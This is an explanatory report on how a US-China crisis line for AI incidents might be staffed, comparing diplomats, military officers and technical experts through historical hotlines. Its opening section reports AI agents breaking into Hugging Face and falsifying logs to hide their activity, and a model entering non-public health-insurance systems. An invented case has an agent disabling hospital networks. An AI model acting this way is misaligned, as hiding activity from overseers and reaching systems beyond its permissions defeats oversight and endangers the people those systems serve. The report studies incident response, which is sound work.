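# Who would answer an AI crisis line between states: staff, technical experts, message formats and test calls

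## What an AI crisis line is, and what governments have said about its staff

An AI crisis line is a standing channel between governments for urgent messages about AI incidents, by voice, text or both. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers people or property and needs an urgent response. A government can use the line to warn another of an incident, or to ask whether a problem in its own territory started in the other's. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but neither has said who will answer it.

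Two events of 2026 suggest what the messages might concern. The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Nobody has said whether either event would be serious enough for a crisis line, but the Australian one is the kind that a line between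 states could cover, because an American company's model entered another government's computers.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Leaders may be asleep when a message arrives, so a more junior person on shift, called the duty officer, has to receive it first and decide whom to wake. Duty officers often sit in a watch centre, an office staffed day and night to receive and pass on urgent messages.

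A point of contact is a named office or person whom another state may approach on a given subject. Unlike a crisis line, it does not have to be staffed around the clock. Washington and Beijing could establish points of contact simply by exchanging the names of two office directors.

A notification is a message telling another state that an incident has happened or may affect it. The sender may want only an acknowledgement in return. A question such as "Is this yours, and can you stop it?" requires much more from the person who receives it.

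### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The proposal became public on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to reporters after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He said the two sides had discussed risks including out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026).

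Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as Berkowitz quotes it, and a separate "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "SI" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese list uses "AI". The seventh of that list's eight items covers the same two measures. In the English version, released by the state news agency Xinhua and carried in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides set up an AI Dialogue, schedule the next exchange for November 2026, and "also agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

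Press reports sometimes treat the dialogue and the channel as the same thing. The dialogue is a series of meetings, so officials have time to prepare and can choose a delegation to suit the agenda. The channel is the crisis line, and its staff cannot choose when a call comes or what it is about.

The word Bessent used in September, "notification", is also narrower than "communication", the word in the two official texts. Staff who only pass on notifications could do much of their work by filling in a form, but communication would also require them to handle replies. One word in a press briefing is weak evidence of what the governments intend, but they will have to decide which they mean before they can choose suitable staff.

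The Chinese list covers military matters in a separate paragraph, outside the eight numbered items, in which the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the faster work on military crisis communications as two results of the summit. The AI line is therefore not a branch of the military one on paper, but nothing in either text would stop the same officers from answering both.

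Bessent discussed the dialogue again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the channel is meant to let each side alert the other promptly to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was still being set up seven weeks after the summit.

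He did not name an operator. Arab48 had pointed out in September that the White House document identifies no agency to run the channel, no procedure and no types of incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes found the same gaps in the public record and added that neither side had explained what should happen after an alert.

Economic and trade officials have handled the matter so far, rather than the offices one might expect to run an emergency line. A finance minister proposed the channel to a vice premier during tariff talks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism and would continue follow-up work there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry has said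 it would answer the line. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a faint hint that the job might go elsewhere when he said that political and diplomatic channels should play a coordinating role in the relationship, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. But he was speaking about relations as a whole, and he also said that the militaries should keep up regular dialogue.

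### After the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times (2026). Its account of the meeting does not mention an agency or a contact. China's readout also mentions an action plan for the relationship in general. The White House had not yet published its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day.

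Bessent made the only new claim about AI, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, writing after 22 November, notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement concerns weapons and commanders, and does not address who would staff the crisis line.

As of the last week of November 2026, the press had reported no session of the AI dialogue since September, no agency in charge of the channel and no named contact on either side, though officials may have met without announcing it. The two governments have been quicker to publicise their new Board of Trade, which came out of the same summits. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even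 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and the two states in it are nobody in particular.

It is 02:00 in the capital of state A and mid-afternoon in state B, where engineers at a group of hospitals find an AI agent disabling their network. Laboratory results have stopped reaching the wards, and the agent is moving from one server to the next. B's investigators trace it to a company in state A. They cannot tell whether the company gave the agent this task, whether a thief has taken it over, or whether it began with a harmless instruction and went wrong. A's government knows nothing about this. B's government decides to use the crisis line.

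Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two sides in the talks would probably concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. He gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

It also shows that Bessent's description is ambiguous. EconoTimes paraphrases him as saying that either government could notify the other of a serious incident "involving its SI models". If "its" means the sender's own models, the duty to warn falls on A, whose officials are asleep and unaware of the incident. B has the facts, and B's message would be part warning and part demand for help.

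### What one call involves

Neither government has published a procedure for its duty officers, but any such call involves seven tasks: receiving the message, authenticating it, translating it, judging how serious it is, reaching someone with authority, replying, and following up.

Whoever receives a message has to be awake in the room with working equipment, log the time, and tell B that the message has arrived. The job requires the reliability of a good night-shift worker, and few senior scientists or ambassadors would want it.

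A's duty officer then has to establish that the message comes from B's government. A hoaxer might want A to shut down a healthy company, or just want to see the two governments alarm each other. Voice cloning is cheap, so a familiar voice is poor proof of identity. The officer needs training in secure communications, including codes and call-back procedures, and the nerve to insist on them even if the caller is angry.

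Translating the messages requires a linguist with some technical vocabulary. B's message may contain a word that can mean either "the agent has escaped the company's control" or "the agent has exceeded its permissions". A's government would wake many officials over the first meaning, but the second might describe badly configured software.

To judge how serious the incident is, someone who knows how AI agents work has to ask whether the agent is still running, whether copies of it exist elsewhere, whether it can spread beyond the hospitals, and whether the company can switch it off. The judgement is also political, because B may suspect that A's government is behind the attack, and an engineer may diagnose the agent correctly but miss that suspicion. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries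 have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Next, the duty officer must know A's own government well enough to reach someone who can act. A regulator, a minister or a judge may have the power to order a private company to stop a program at 02:00, or it may be quickest to telephone the company's night engineer and ask. How senior the person should be depends on the harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly go up to both countries' leaders. An incident affecting a hospital network can probably go to someone less senior, but a duty officer who has never seen such a case has to decide how senior, and risks blame whether or not they wake the president.

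Whoever drafts A's reply has to be frank enough to calm B without promising anything that A cannot deliver by morning. B wants to hear that A is stopping the agent. A's lawyers will not want the reply to admit responsibility, and its security officials will not want details of the company's model to leave the country. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

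Follow-up can last for weeks. The first message will contain mistakes, and someone must correct them, keep a record, tell B when the agent has stopped and help work out the cause. Part of this work is attribution, or deciding which system, company or state caused an incident. Attribution relies on investigators, access to the company's logs and sometimes secret intelligence, and it suits people whose strength is patience rather than speed.

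The order can vary. A sensible officer acknowledges the message before anyone has judged it, and B has to judge seriousness on its own side before it sends anything. Several people can share the work, but someone has to be the duty officer, and the choice of that person determines which of these skills are in the room at 02:00 and which are available only by telephone.

### The candidates

Diplomats from the US State Department or the Chinese foreign ministry could staff the line, since they are skilled at careful wording and know the other government. Military duty officers could also staff it, because they already work overnight and have a chain of command that reaches the national leader. Intelligence staff handle secrets and investigate who is behind events. Scientists from an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, could read a description of a misbehaving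 AI agent and know what to ask next. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Technical regulators, such as those at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator, deal with the companies that run the models.

Of the people who have commented on the new channel, Triolo has been the most specific about staff. "There would likely need to be some technical staff dedicated to this function," he told VOA, and he suggested that they could work within existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for each side to send both senior officials and real technical experts to the dialogue. A delegation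 can easily include both because it has several members and knows the date in advance, but a crisis line's night shift may be only one person.

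## The case for diplomats

If only one person is on duty at 02:00, there is a good argument for making that person a diplomat. Foreign ministries exist to tell other governments where their own government stands, so a message from one carries the state's authority. The ministries employ linguists, and their staff know how another government is likely to read a phrase. They also keep talking to governments with which their own has suspended nearly all other dealings.

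The best evidence for having diplomats answer the line comes from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a watch centre in the US State Department that exchanges notifications with Russia and more than 50 other partners. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up a pair of centres, which began work in April 1988. Most of the messages are about weapons and troops, including notices of missile launches, bomber flights and military exercises.

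### A shift at the centre

The American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day. According to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), its staff are Foreign Service officers (career diplomats), civil servants and technical support personnel. TIME described a handful of them at work in late 2023, in a windowless room on the department's fifth floor. It also described two back-up facilities elsewhere and connections to Moscow by satellite and undersea cable.

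Watch officers handle the messages, and communications specialists operate the terminals. The treaty requires an officer qualified in Russian to be on duty at all times, according to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Officers also translate from French, German, Spanish and Italian. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS, describes the director as a State Department official and the deputy as a senior active-duty military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. The deputy presumably helps the diplomats get answers from the people who control the missiles.

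When a notification arrives, an officer translates it into English and sends it to the relevant agencies over the State Department's own message system and networks that the agencies share. Officers deal with the most urgent messages first. When a message cannot wait for a written translation, the officer telephones military and intelligence agencies on a secure line. At each step, officers follow written procedures, which support staff keep up to date with the other agencies.

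Those other agencies draft the outgoing messages and send them to the centre. Watch officers check that each draft follows the agreed form and complies with the treaty, other staff review it, and the centre transmits it in English for the receiving side to translate. The officers decide how quickly a message must travel and who should get it, but nobody on the shift has to work out what a missile movement means for the balance of forces.

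The centre's staff have had plenty of practice at handling routine military data. The centre exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with Moscow in its first nine months. The two sides later exchanged over 25,000 under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Yearly figures that the centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to about 33,000 messages with all partners between 2017 and 2022. Only 26 of these were cybersecurity notifications, the category closest to an AI incident, so the staff have hardly ever handled a report of something going wrong inside a computer network.

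In the early 1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would help manage nuclear crises as well as prevent them. The US and Soviet governments settled for a secure channel for notifications, partly because the Soviet delegation wanted to keep the work narrow. An AI crisis line that also handles questions and replies would be closer to the senators' proposal than to what the two governments built.

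### When other lines close

The centre can send messages that no treaty requires. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert, which Moscow could have mistaken for preparation to strike Russia. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the centre to send a message explaining the alert, which included the sentence "This is not directed at Russia". It helped that the watch officers worked in a department run by an official senior enough to speak for the government.

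The line also stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia sent 891 New START notifications that year, more than in 2021. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the daily updates on its nuclear forces stopped, but both centres stayed staffed and kept exchanging test and maintenance messages. State Department officials told TIME they expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level.

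This is weaker evidence for diplomats than it appears, because only one of the two offices is diplomatic. The Russian centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and nothing in the record shows that the diplomats were the reason the two offices kept in touch through a war.

A near-disaster in 1995 counts even more heavily against foreign ministries. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the defence ministry, and nobody has publicly explained why. The crews of Russia's early-warning system did not know what they were looking at. President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert and discussed with his commanders for several minutes whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the Russian risk reduction centre would have got the notice to the right people. That seems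 likely, but the centre would have done so from inside the defence ministry. The episode suggests that a foreign ministry should run a crisis line only if it has a watch centre whose staff are required to pass messages on and know where to send them.

The comparison with AI is also limited. Governments own their nuclear weapons, and most notifications announce something the sender has done or is about to do. In the hospital case, however, A's government learns of the incident only from B.

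China may also be a less dependable partner on such a line than Russia has been. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. They still prefer to give an AI line to civilian agencies, because they think political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. The line would be much slower if an officer in Beijing needed permission to acknowledge a message. China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

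### The centre in 2026

New START, which produced about two-fifths of the centre's messages in 2022, expired in February 2026. The centre has other work, including notifications about chemical weapons and European armed forces. The Congressional Research Service reported on 19 November that Russian officials say they remain committed to notifying Washington of ballistic missile launches and to nuclear crisis communication.

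The centre's place in the State Department is less clear. A 2024 US State Department recruitment notice, *Foreign Affairs Officer*, puts it in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. The department merged that bureau with its nonproliferation bureau in July 2025 to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, as the under secretary in charge, Thomas DiNanno (2026), told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. The centre probably moved with its parent bureau, but no public document found so far confirms this. Funding may be a bigger worry than where the centre sits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that cuts at the State Department have reduced its capacity for arms control, though it does not single out the centre.

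In March, two members of Congress, William Keating and Michael Baumgartner, introduced the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), which would establish the centre in law and have it report directly to the under secretary. The bill would also require at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and is proficient in technical arms-control matters. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as a proposal in November.

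The language requirement would matter for an AI crisis line with Beijing. The US State Department's page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, archived in December 2020, lists six working languages, and Chinese is not one of them. Keeping one linguist on duty around the clock takes at least five people working forty-hour weeks, without allowing for leave. In 2023 the centre was testing machine translation in case it could not find enough people for every language it might need.

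### Three lines for cyber incidents

Washington and Moscow have already tried to fit computer emergencies into this system. In June 2013 they announced three channels. *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, describes them. The two countries' computer emergency readiness teams, the national specialists who respond to cyberattacks, would exchange technical information about malicious software. The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern". The White House and the Kremlin would manage a crisis over a direct voice line.

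Under this arrangement, engineers could talk to engineers without turning each new virus into a diplomatic question, and the leaders' advisers could stay out of it until something serious happened. The watch officers handled matters in between. If state B's government wanted to ask whether state A was behind the attack on its hospitals, it would naturally send a formal inquiry to the centre, while B's engineers would send the technical evidence to their counterparts. Washington and Beijing have announced only one channel for AI incidents, so whoever answers it may have to do the work of the engineers, the watch officers and the advisers.

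The Obama administration made the best-known use of the cyber arrangement on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when it warned Moscow about interference. VOA cites a report by the columnist David Ignatius that the message went through the centre on a template designed for crisis communication. It was text rather than a call, since the centre's line carries emails and attachments. An American official gave NBC Philadelphia's parent network one passage, which read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message added that the United States would hold Russia to those standards.

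There is little public evidence of the message's effect. The Emptywheel blog post *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of "Red Phone" Call* (2016) reports that a senior intelligence official described the message to NBC as muddled, but that is one anonymous opinion at second hand. The channel carried the message, and if the wording was unclear, the people who drafted it were probably at fault rather than the officers who transmitted it. The message was also a threat about something Washington believed Moscow was doing on purpose, whereas the centres exist to prevent misunderstandings, which makes them better suited to AI accidents.

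### Who would take the job

The obvious policy office in Washington is the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which came out of the 2025 reorganisation and leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. Karson and Koh suggest a State Department lead for the AI channel, with support from CAISI. The bureau answers to the same under secretary as the arms-control bureau, so it could write the policy while the existing watch centre staffed the desk at night.

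But the bureau's mission is a strange fit for a line about shared accidents. DiNanno told senators that it exists to counter adversaries' use of new technology, and that its AI work includes "imposing costs on adversaries who engage in malicious behavior with AI systems". An official in Beijing might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to that office. Routing reports through the watch centre would help a little, since its officers have decades of practice at receiving a rival's messages without arguing about them.

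Two departments in China's foreign ministry could plausibly answer a crisis line. The Department of Arms Control is more involved in AI. Its director-general, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs and co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs knows the Americans better and led the Chinese delegation to the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The arms-control department seems the stronger candidate because its officials already follow AI and are used to messages whose exact wording matters. Neither department is known to have a night watch for AI incidents. China has some experience with military notifications through diplomatic channels, which its 1996 and 1997 border agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states allow.

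### Whether routing is enough

The usual objection to all these people is that they could not judge a technical report. Karson and Koh say flatly that China's foreign ministry lacks technical expertise. The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of US administration mainly because it relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff. That explanation is hard to test, since a new administration might also have dropped a channel staffed by scientists. It also concerns a dialogue, in which delegates have to discuss how to test AI models, a bigger job than a duty officer's.

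Defenders of diplomats can argue that a watch officer only has to route the report to someone who understands it. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has worked this way since 1988. Its watch officers do not need to be missile engineers, because the agreed form identifies the type of message and the procedures specify who should receive it.

The reply works less well for AI, because even deciding where to send the report takes some technical judgement. An officer who cannot tell a minor fault from an emergency will not know whom to alert.

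Officers could avoid much of this problem by following a simple rule of waking a technical specialist for every message that is not a test. If AI incidents prove as rare on the new line as cyber notifications were on the old one, at about four a year, a few wasted nights would be acceptable. If messages came every week, the rule would become a burden, and officers would be tempted to guess which ones mattered.

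It also does not solve the problem of authority. When a nuclear notification raises a question, the watch officer can telephone the armed forces, which control the weapons. A foreign ministry does not control an AI company, and its duty officer may not know who does.

### The hospital call

Suppose two states, A and B, have both copied the American centre. A message from B appears on a screen in A's foreign ministry at 02:00, and an officer there logs and acknowledges it within a couple of minutes. The officer can easily authenticate the message because it came over a secure link that runs only between the two centres.

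The officer reads B's language well and has translated arms-control notices for years, but can't tell whether the word means "escaped" or "exceeded its permissions". The officer sends both readings to A's technical staff and asks B which one it meant.

Further down, B "reserves the right to take all necessary measures". The officer sees that B suspects A's government of ordering the attack. She phones the senior diplomat on call, who agrees that they should wake the foreign minister.

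The officer has less success stopping the agent. The foreign ministry cannot give the company orders, and the procedures list only a daytime number for A's AI safety institute. The officer tries the cybersecurity agency, whose duty officer has heard of the company and promises to find somebody there.

Meanwhile the senior diplomat drafts a reply. B's government would like to hear that A's government had nothing to do with the attack. The diplomat believes that is true, but nobody has checked, and a denial that A had to withdraw in the morning would be worse than none. So the diplomat writes that A is treating the report as urgent, is trying to reach the company, and will write again at 03:30 whether or not it has news. B's government now knows that someone in A is awake and taking the report seriously. But the agent has moved to another server, and the cybersecurity agency is still looking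 for the engineer.

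## The case for military duty officers or intelligence staff

The diplomat in A's foreign ministry lost time because few of the people she needed were awake. Armed forces have less of this problem because they staff command centres every night of the year. They also run their own secure equipment and rehearse what to do when something goes wrong. A duty officer can usually reach a general within minutes, who can then give orders to the forces under his command.

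The case for military staff is strongest when the AI system at fault is a weapon. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous craft that malfunctions, or loses contact with its swarm, in the South China Sea. US commanders would want to tell the Chinese military at once that the craft's movements were not deliberate. Since the American armed forces know what the craft was supposed to do and the Chinese armed forces must decide whether to shoot at it, going through a foreign ministry would only add a step. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend adapting existing defence channels for military AI problems "in the physical world".

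The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reported the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement. That understanding would not remove the need for military duty officers or intelligence staff, because a drone can drift off course without anyone deciding that it should.

### The direct link at the Pentagon

Soldiers run the American end of the direct link between Washington and Moscow, although the messages are between the two leaders. The link opened on 30 August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a post on the blog Electrospaces. The first version of the link carried only text, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains,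 and its American terminal was in the National Military Command Center, a watch centre in the Pentagon.

The hotline terminal is still in the Pentagon. Six teams of two take turns on eight-hour shifts, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, and a commissioned officer with the title of Presidential Translator leads each team. They normally report to the general or admiral in charge of the command centre, but when a real message arrives from Moscow, they lock the doors and report directly to the president. But when Moscow sent its first message in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and not, as he had supposed, in the White House. He ordered that the two be connected quickly.

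The early translators had years of language training. Glenn Nordin, who worked on the link from 1963 to 1966, said he had spent a year at the Army's language school, served in Germany as a linguist, and studied for two years under Soviet defectors (Vergun, 2013, *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*). There was so little to do on the link that his team also edited a daily summary of military events for the secretary of defense. An AI crisis line would probably be quiet on most nights too, and a command centre can give its staff other work.

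Some of the translators are now civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Language Specialist* (2026), a job notice from April, advertises a position as one of three translators on rotating shifts, with a salary of about $122,000 to $158,000 a year. Applicants need to know American and Russian affairs in fields including science, technology and nuclear matters. The Pentagon's language school, DLIFLC, trains and certifies the presidential translators. Civilians staffed the Moscow end, according to the Electrospaces post.

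Nobody on these shifts decides what a message means for American policy. The link therefore shows that a military watch centre can get a foreign message to the president at any hour, but it is poor evidence that the centre's officers could judge an AI incident. They may also have handled few real messages lately, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* found no public sign that either government had used the link over that war.

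### The line over Syria

American and Russian officers had far more practice talking to each other about Syria. Russia began bombing there in September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already fighting the Islamic State group (ISIS). The two militaries set up a "deconfliction" line to keep their forces out of each other's way. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) describes a 24-hour telephone link between mid-level American officers at an air operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers at Khmeimim air base in Syria. Generals had their own channels, up to the two countries' most senior officers, Joseph Dunford and Valery Gerasimov. US law barred military cooperation with Russia, so the Americans told the Russians just enough to avoid a clash.

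The number of calls rose and fell with the fighting. The Oman Observer's *US, Russia military hotlines hum as Syria war tightens* reports 10 to 12 calls a day in the summer of 2017, and The Washington Times (2017) reports 15 to 20 a day in October. Proto Thema (2017) reported that by December the American team described its work as "sporadic". Team members called the conversations cordial, and one joked that it was like speaking to a distant cousin.

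Some calls were much less friendly. In 2017 a Russian general, Vladimir Zarudnitsky, called without warning and told the coalition's commander, Stephen Townsend, to evacuate a small American base within 48 hours or face attack. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret. Townsend asked whether Zarudnitsky wanted to talk or fight, and Zarudnitsky backed down.

Townsend then decided he needed a second team, for ground operations, at his own headquarters. Robert Hamilton, the US Army colonel who led it, recalls in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022) that he had four interpreters. An interpreter in the same room, unlike one in another country, can mute the telephone and confer with the commander. Hamilton's own job was to explain Russian behaviour to American generals. He had seen a delegation work without such advice at ceasefire talks in Geneva in 2016. The American team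 there at first consisted of military technical experts and Middle East specialists, who came back from meetings wondering why the Russians kept lying to them. A crisis line staffed only by AI engineers could likewise have no one able to explain the other state's behaviour.

The line also did little to restrain the Russians. Their headquarters would call or email to say it was about to strike ISIS fighters at a certain place. The Americans would reply that their local partners, the Syrian Democratic Forces, were there, and ask the Russians to call off the strike. Hamilton writes that in most cases the Russians went ahead with it.

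### The fighting near Khasham

The line's hardest test came on 7 February 2018 near Khasham, in eastern Syria. For a week the coalition had watched troops and equipment gather near a position where American advisers were working with the Syrian Democratic Forces. Its officers had used the line to remind the Russians who was there. That evening an estimated 300 to 500 fighters attacked, backed by tanks and artillery. According to U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), American officers telephoned the Russians again as soon as the attack began, and coalition officials approved strikes after those calls. The strikes lasted more than three hours. The first American count was about 100 attackers killed, and later estimates were higher. Many of the attackers were Russian mercenaries.

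The Americans needed to know whether these were Russian troops and whether Moscow could stop them. State B would ask much the same about an AI agent. That April, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told senators that the Russian command in Syria had said the attackers were "not their people". With that assurance, he said, he ordered the force destroyed (Washington Free Beacon, 2018).

Officials and analysts disagreed afterwards about whether the answer was true. *Fewer Russian Mercenaries Entering Syria Since Airstrike* (2018) reports that Mattis had no evidence that the Russian officers on the line had been dishonest. According to Code and Dagger's *Intel Chief*, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, told senators that the Americans did not think Russia had directed the attack. But Hamilton (2018), in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria*, doubts that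 the mercenaries attacked without Russia's approval or at least its knowledge. The officers who answered the telephone may have been honest but unaware of what others in Moscow knew.

The calls probably helped keep American and regular Russian forces from fighting each other, but they did not stop the attack. The answer "not ours" also made it easier for the Americans to strike. Similarly, if A's government truthfully says that a runaway AI agent is not its own, B's government may feel free to attack the company's servers, which are in A's territory.

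Mercenaries moved too close again the following month. This time Dunford and Gerasimov spoke, and the mercenaries pulled back, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Mattis*. Mattis credited the deconfliction line, but the pullback seems to have resulted from a conversation between two men far senior to any duty officer.

### The Defense Telephone Link

The American and Chinese militaries have a much worse record. Their Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008, works more like an appointment system than an emergency number. One side requests a call or videoconference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Karson and Koh describe the 48 hours as advance notice needed to set up a call. Fortune adds that the agreement does not stop senior officials from talking immediately if both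 sides want to.

In several crises the Chinese side has not wanted to talk. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Wei's ministry explained five days later that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) describes refusing American calls during crises as Beijing's consistent practice.

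The link has at least one reported success. Ruhl notes that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley is said to have used it to promise his counterpart that there would be none.

The Chinese staff who answered the telephone do not seem to have been the problem. David Sedney, the former Pentagon official who negotiated the link, told Fortune that they picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call was more sensitive, they promised to get back to the Americans once their leaders were ready to talk, and then nothing happened. The article also describes a political system in which leaders consult slowly and do not let generals speak for themselves in real time, and a suspicion in Beijing that Americans use hotlines to escape the consequences of a provocation.

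Soldiers answered the telephone on both the Syrian and the Chinese lines, so using soldiers cannot by itself explain why one worked better. Over Syria, officers had permission to discuss a narrow subject, and their own pilots were at risk if they stopped talking. On the Chinese line, the Defense Telephone Link, staff apparently had permission to do little more than greet the caller. Beijing would have to let its duty officers acknowledge an AI incident and answer basic factual questions without first asking for approval, whichever ministry employed them.

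### Do military channels close first?

Karson and Koh expect political quarrels to disrupt military channels more than civilian ones, but the record only partly supports this. The strongest example followed the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China cancelled three sets of military talks in protest, and the Defense Telephone Link fell into disuse. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended the hotline, but Karson and Koh say that it never did so formally and that the cancellations made the link unusable in practice. The US and Chinese presidents agreed to restore military contacts only in November 2023, and communication remained limited even then.

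But the Chinese announcement that cancelled the military talks also suspended civilian cooperation in five areas, including climate change and drug trafficking. During the balloon dispute, Washington called off a diplomatic visit by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The unanswered calls in 1999 and 2001 were on the Beijing–Washington hotline, which serves the political leaders. In these disputes, military channels generally closed at the same time as civilian ones.

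American and Russian officers have kept talking during crises. In 2017 the two militaries continued to use their contacts despite Moscow's threat to treat aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets, VOA reported. Russia announced several times that it was suspending the Syria line, but Weiss and Ng found that it never shut the line down. Nearly three weeks after the fighting near Khasham, the American commander for the Middle East, Joseph Votel, told lawmakers that nothing had changed on the line, according to Code and Dagger's *US, Russia Still Talking on De-Conflicting Line After Deadly Mercenary Debacle*. The Pentagon opened a new line to the Russian military on 1 March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American staff answered it daily at a headquarters in Stuttgart, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

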